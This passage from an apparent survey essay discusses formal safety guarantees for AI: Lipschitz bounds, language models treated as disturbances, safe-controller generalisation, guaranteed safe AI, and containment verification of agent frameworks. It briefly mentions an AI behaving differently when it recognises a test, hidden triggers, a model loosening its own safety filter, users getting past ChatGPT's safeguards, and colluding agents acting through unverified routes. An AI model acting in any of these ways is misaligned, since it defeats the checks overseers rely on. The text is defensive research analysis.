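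Measuring a contraction would still not show that the record remains informative. A compressor that turned every record into a blank page would satisfy the inequality with e = 0, with the blank page as its ideal record, so it would be perfectly stable but useless because it kept no information. Bai and colleagues have a separate theorem about how much information survives, but it also assumes a limit on the loss.

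In a group of agents, the constants multiply. Suppose one agent's replies change by at most 0.5 per unit of change in what it reads, and a second agent's by at most 3. An exchange between them can then enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.5 per round, or about 58 over ten rounds, even though the first agent reduces every difference it receives. The calculation also requires a complete list of which agents communicate with each other. If agents the engineer assumed were isolated can exchange messages, the true factor may exceed the calculated one.

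### The language model as a disturbance

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the language model out of the fast control loop. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model adjusts settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller acts many times a second. They write the model's choice of settings as

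θ = θ* + δ,

where θ* is the ideal choice and δ is the model's error. If the controller's command has a Lipschitz constant L_κ with respect to the settings, the error changes the command by at most L_κ·|δ|. Suppose the ideal cruising speed for the corridor robot is 0.5 m/s, the language model chooses 0.8 m/s, and L_κ is 1. The command is then off by at most 0.3 m/s, and engineers can treat this as a disturbance, just as in input-to-state safety.

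This is a real improvement on assuming that text transformations are smooth. The engineer designed the controller and can compute L_κ from its equations. What remains unknown is δ. Du and Chan assume that

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε),

so that for every error size ε there is a limit β on the probability of exceeding it.

That probability applies to each call to the language model. If the robot calls it every ten seconds, an eight-hour shift contains 2,880 calls. If each call has a 0.1% chance of an error above 0.3 m/s and errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error during the shift is 94%. To keep that chance below 1% without assuming independence, the engineer needs β(0.3) to be at most about 3.5 in a million. Even then, β(0.3) does not limit how large those rare errors can be.

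Du and Chan call their argument a design template, not a theorem. They acknowledge that δ is not yet a bounded disturbance, because language models can be confident when they are wrong, and they regard finding a bound as the field's most important open theoretical problem. Conformal prediction is one candidate method for finding it, but it again requires the assumption that future cases resemble past ones.

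A safety filter placed after the language model removes the need to bound some of the model's errors. If the model commands 5 m/s near a pedestrian, the filter cuts the speed to what the gap allows, no matter how unsafe the command. This protection fails if the model can change the filter's settings, and the survey includes constraints among the things a language model may set. A model that changed the minimum gap from 1 m to 0.1 m would leave the filter enforcing the wrong limit. The engineer therefore has to set the safety limits, or at least their minimum values, where the model cannot change them.

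According to Du and Chan's survey, guarantees weaken as the language model gets closer to the fast control loop. In LLM4PLC, a model writes code for industrial controllers, and engineers can verify the code before using it. RT-2, a model that issues robot actions directly, has essentially no formal guarantees. Researchers have analysed groups of agents the least relative to how much people use them. Some drone swarms combine a language model that proposes waypoints with a filter that prevents collisions, but almost none of the work in the survey certifies the behaviour of the group as a whole. When agents exchange sentences instead of numbers, it is unclear what a proof that they reach agreement would have to establish.

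### Safe behaviour on new tasks

Agents often face tasks they were not trained on. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) ask whether safe behaviour is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks than competent behaviour. They compare how sharply the best controller changes with the task, with and without the requirement to withstand worst-case disturbances.

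Their theorem concerns linear systems, in which the state x changes according to

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + D·w_t,

where u is the command and w is a disturbance. The cost of each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q defines the task by specifying which deviations matter, and R sets the cost of effort. The unconstrained controller minimises the expected cost under random disturbances. The safe controller minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of limited total size. Both multiply the state by a matrix K that depends on Q.

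Let L_safe and L_free be the Lipschitz constants of the two mappings from Q to K. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

L_safe ≥ c³ / (‖A‖·(2 + 4‖B‖²·‖R⁻¹‖)) · L_free.

The norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the directions in which A has the strongest effect for the least effort match those of B.

The theorem has three conditions. Deviations must die out quickly, which requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.26 when ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ both equal 1. The matrices A, B and D must be symmetric and commute with one another and with R, so that the proof can split the problem into separate one-dimensional problems. Finally, A and D must not be zero in the direction that determines c.

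Consider a one-dimensional example in which x changes to 0.05x + u + w and the cost is q·x² + u². As q increases from 0 to 1, the unconstrained controller's gain changes by at most about 0.05 per unit of q. The safe controller's gain changes by about 1.05 per unit until q reaches 0.0475, and then stays constant. The ratio of these two rates is 21, while the theorem guarantees only 3.3. If we replace 0.05 with 0.2, the true ratio is 6 but the theorem guarantees only 0.83, so it no longer establishes that the safe mapping is steeper.

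Slutzky and colleagues point out that the guaranteed ratio can be arbitrarily large or less than one. It becomes large only when ‖A‖ is close to zero. In the one-dimensional example, the ratio grows because L_free shrinks towards zero while L_safe approaches 1. The safe gain never exceeds 0.05 in size there, so a steep mapping need not cause large control errors.

In experiments on four-dimensional linear systems, the estimated L_safe was consistently larger than L_free, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold. Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate either a teacher that took safety into account or one that ignored it. The table gives the average distance between each agent's output and its teacher's, in units that differ between settings.

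| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, finite data | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Linear system, finite data | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids banned regions | 0.61 | 145 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
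| Language-model agent | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The language-model agent was a small Llama 3.2 model that learned from GPT-5.2 to manage customer records in a simulated browser. For example, the safe teacher notified the user before saving personal information and warned about invalid email addresses. On new tasks, the agent imitated the safe teacher much less accurately.

The difference in this last test may have another cause. The safe teacher had the safety requirements in its prompt, but the paper does not list them among the student's inputs. The student therefore had to infer the rules from examples, and might have done better on new tasks if it had been given the requirements. The errors also measure distance from the teacher, not how often anything unsafe happened. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only imitation, and that the theory uses the Lipschitz constant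 as a stand-in for the difficulty of generalising.

If the result holds more widely, certification across tasks requires checking more tasks. By the covering argument, a ratio of 21 multiplies the number of tasks to check by 21 if one number describes each task, and by 441 if two numbers do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal applies formal guarantees to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches with three components:

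- World model: a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- Safety specification: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- Verifier: a procedure that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The corridor certificate fits this scheme. Its world model is the pedestrian predictor together with the robot's equations, its specification is a gap of at least 1 m, and its verifier is the solver that checks the barrier conditions. For a general AI agent, the specification might instead prohibit actions that cause harm to a person, which requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them.

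The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that nothing can go wrong. It may be a sound upper limit on the probability of violating the specification, or an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation. More computation reduces only errors in the calculation, so if the world model understates the probability of an accident, the estimate converges to the wrong answer.

The strongest argument for the proposal is that testing can miss unsafe behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, or contain a hidden trigger that testers cannot feasibly find. A proof that covers all inputs includes the ones testers did not think of. People who rely on the proof don't have to trust the AI system or whoever wrote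 the proof, because a separate program can check each step.

Other industries already require this kind of evidence. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and a better theory of structures later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers calculate with heavier loads and weaker materials than they expect, so the bridge stands even though their model of wind and steel is wrong in detail.

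The definition of guaranteed safe AI includes the same idea. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, conservatively overapproximate them, meaning that it allows at least everything that could really happen. The worst-case envelopes for pedestrians are one example. If a verifier shows that a plan is safe under each of five models of how people respond, the plan is safe as long as one of the five is right, even if nobody knows which. This is a much weaker requirement than having an accurate model of society.

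### Modelling the environment

The main objection concerns the part of the world model that describes everything outside the machine. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, lists environment modelling among the main challenges for verifying AI systems. For a self-driving car, engineers may not be able to list every relevant variable, let alone describe how the people nearby behave. Seshia also co-authored the guaranteed safe AI proposal, so the objection comes partly from the proposal's own supporters.

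Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is more pessimistic. Dickson argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world, and that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model precisely enough for a proof. For example, a proof that an AI-designed molecule is harmless would require a model of how it affects the human body.

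Proponents can answer part of this. The first argument applies equally to bridges and aircraft, where calculations about simplified models have clearly been worthwhile. The second depends on the premise that the model must be precise, but an overapproximation only has to include every dangerous behaviour. The verifier also does not have to analyse the whole language model, because Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee for the complete system, which may include other software and hardware. Much of the proof can therefore concern a filter or a verified controller.

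A cautious model can permit so many outcomes that no action counts as safe. Suppose an agent writes emails for a company. A model that allows the recipients to do anything in response includes what they will actually do, but it also includes a recipient committing a crime after reading a meeting invitation, so no email is safe under it. To let the agent send any, the engineer has to exclude some human responses, and each exclusion is an assumption about people. In the molecule example, assuming that any untested substance may be toxic rules out the whole project. The robot that freezes in a crowd has the same problem, and the words "if feasible" in the definition do not resolve it.

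Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (The data support a weaker claim, because a car with a true rate of exactly one failure per million miles would still complete such a run 37% of the time.) They then warn that the assessment may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive once they are used to automated cars. This interaction-driven shift would also make a world model fitted to the same drivers out of date, so the example counts against their own proposal too. A proof has an advantage over the test only if its model already allows for the more aggressive drivers.

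Later work has made more progress on proofs than on models. Language models can now write some of the formal specifications and proofs that used to take experts a long time. But Du and Chan, writing two years after the proposal, still find that almost no formal stability analysis exists for systems with a language model in the loop, and that verifying a neural network of that size is computationally infeasible. Faster proof-writing also doesn't help an engineer decide which human responses a model may exclude.

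### Containment verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the agent framework without modelling the AI or the people around it. The framework is the ordinary software that receives the language model's requests and carries them out. It accepts only certain types of action, such as reading a file or making a payment, and a policy defines which of them may take effect in each state.

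For example, a framework might be allowed to pay out at most £500 a day. Its state includes the total paid so far, and before each payment it checks that the new total would not exceed £500. In the proof, the language model is an unspecified procedure that may return any action of the permitted types, so the verifier has to show that the limit holds for every possible sequence of payment requests. This is forward invariance again, with the barrier function h equal to £500 minus the total paid. The system starts with h at £500, and no action can make h negative.

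Because the proof covers every possible request, it can expose mistakes that testers overlook. If the framework accepted a payment of −£1,000 and reduced the running total by £1,000, an agent could then send £1,500. Verification against a policy that limits the money actually sent would fail until someone corrected the code.

The general theorem combines two proofs. The first shows that an abstract model of the framework satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions. The second shows that each step of the real framework matches a step of the abstract model, and that the match preserves the policy. By induction, every step of the real framework also satisfies the policy. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and applied it to PocketFlow, a small open framework for language-model agents. To their knowledge, nobody had formally verified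 an agent framework in this way.

Moon and Varshney also used language models to write the specification and the proofs, which addresses the shortage of proof engineering that Dalrymple and colleagues identified. Dafny checks the proofs, so an incorrect proof does no harm. A poor specification is more dangerous because Dafny can then verify a policy that permits the wrong things. Moon and Varshney added an information barrier to keep the specifications from merely restating the code, and tests to reject empty ones. They still count the final policy among the things users have to trust.

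Users also have to trust Dafny, its compiler and the small piece of code that passes actions to the framework. The guarantee also depends on effect exclusivity, the assumption that everything the agent does to the outside world goes through the verified interface. A bug in Python, the operating system or the hardware could open another route, and the theorem would not cover what the agent did through it. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which restricts the whole program from outside, though the sandbox is not formally verified.

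Moon and Varshney rank containment verification above training and monitoring the AI, because only containment gives a universal guarantee. That ranking is fair for properties of the interface. Training is also meant to instil properties that the interface cannot enforce, such as truthfulness, and they explicitly exclude truthfulness and non-deception from their guarantee. An agent that stays within a limit of £500 a day can still send £400 to a fraudster or write a misleading email to a customer.

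Broad action types weaken the guarantee further. If an agent may run any command on a computer, the policy has to separate harmful commands from harmless ones before they run, for every possible command. A policy that blocks nearly all commands is easy to verify but makes the agent much less useful, while one that permits most of them fails to cover the important effects. The method suits payments, file permissions and network access better than open-ended programming or conversation.

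Twenty agents, each with a verified daily limit of £500, can together pay out £10,000 a day. A shared framework can enforce one limit on their combined payments, but only if every agent has to use it. This limit holds even if the agents collude, because the proof covers every sequence of requests. It does not cover actions that the agents persuade one another, or people who read their messages, to take through other systems.
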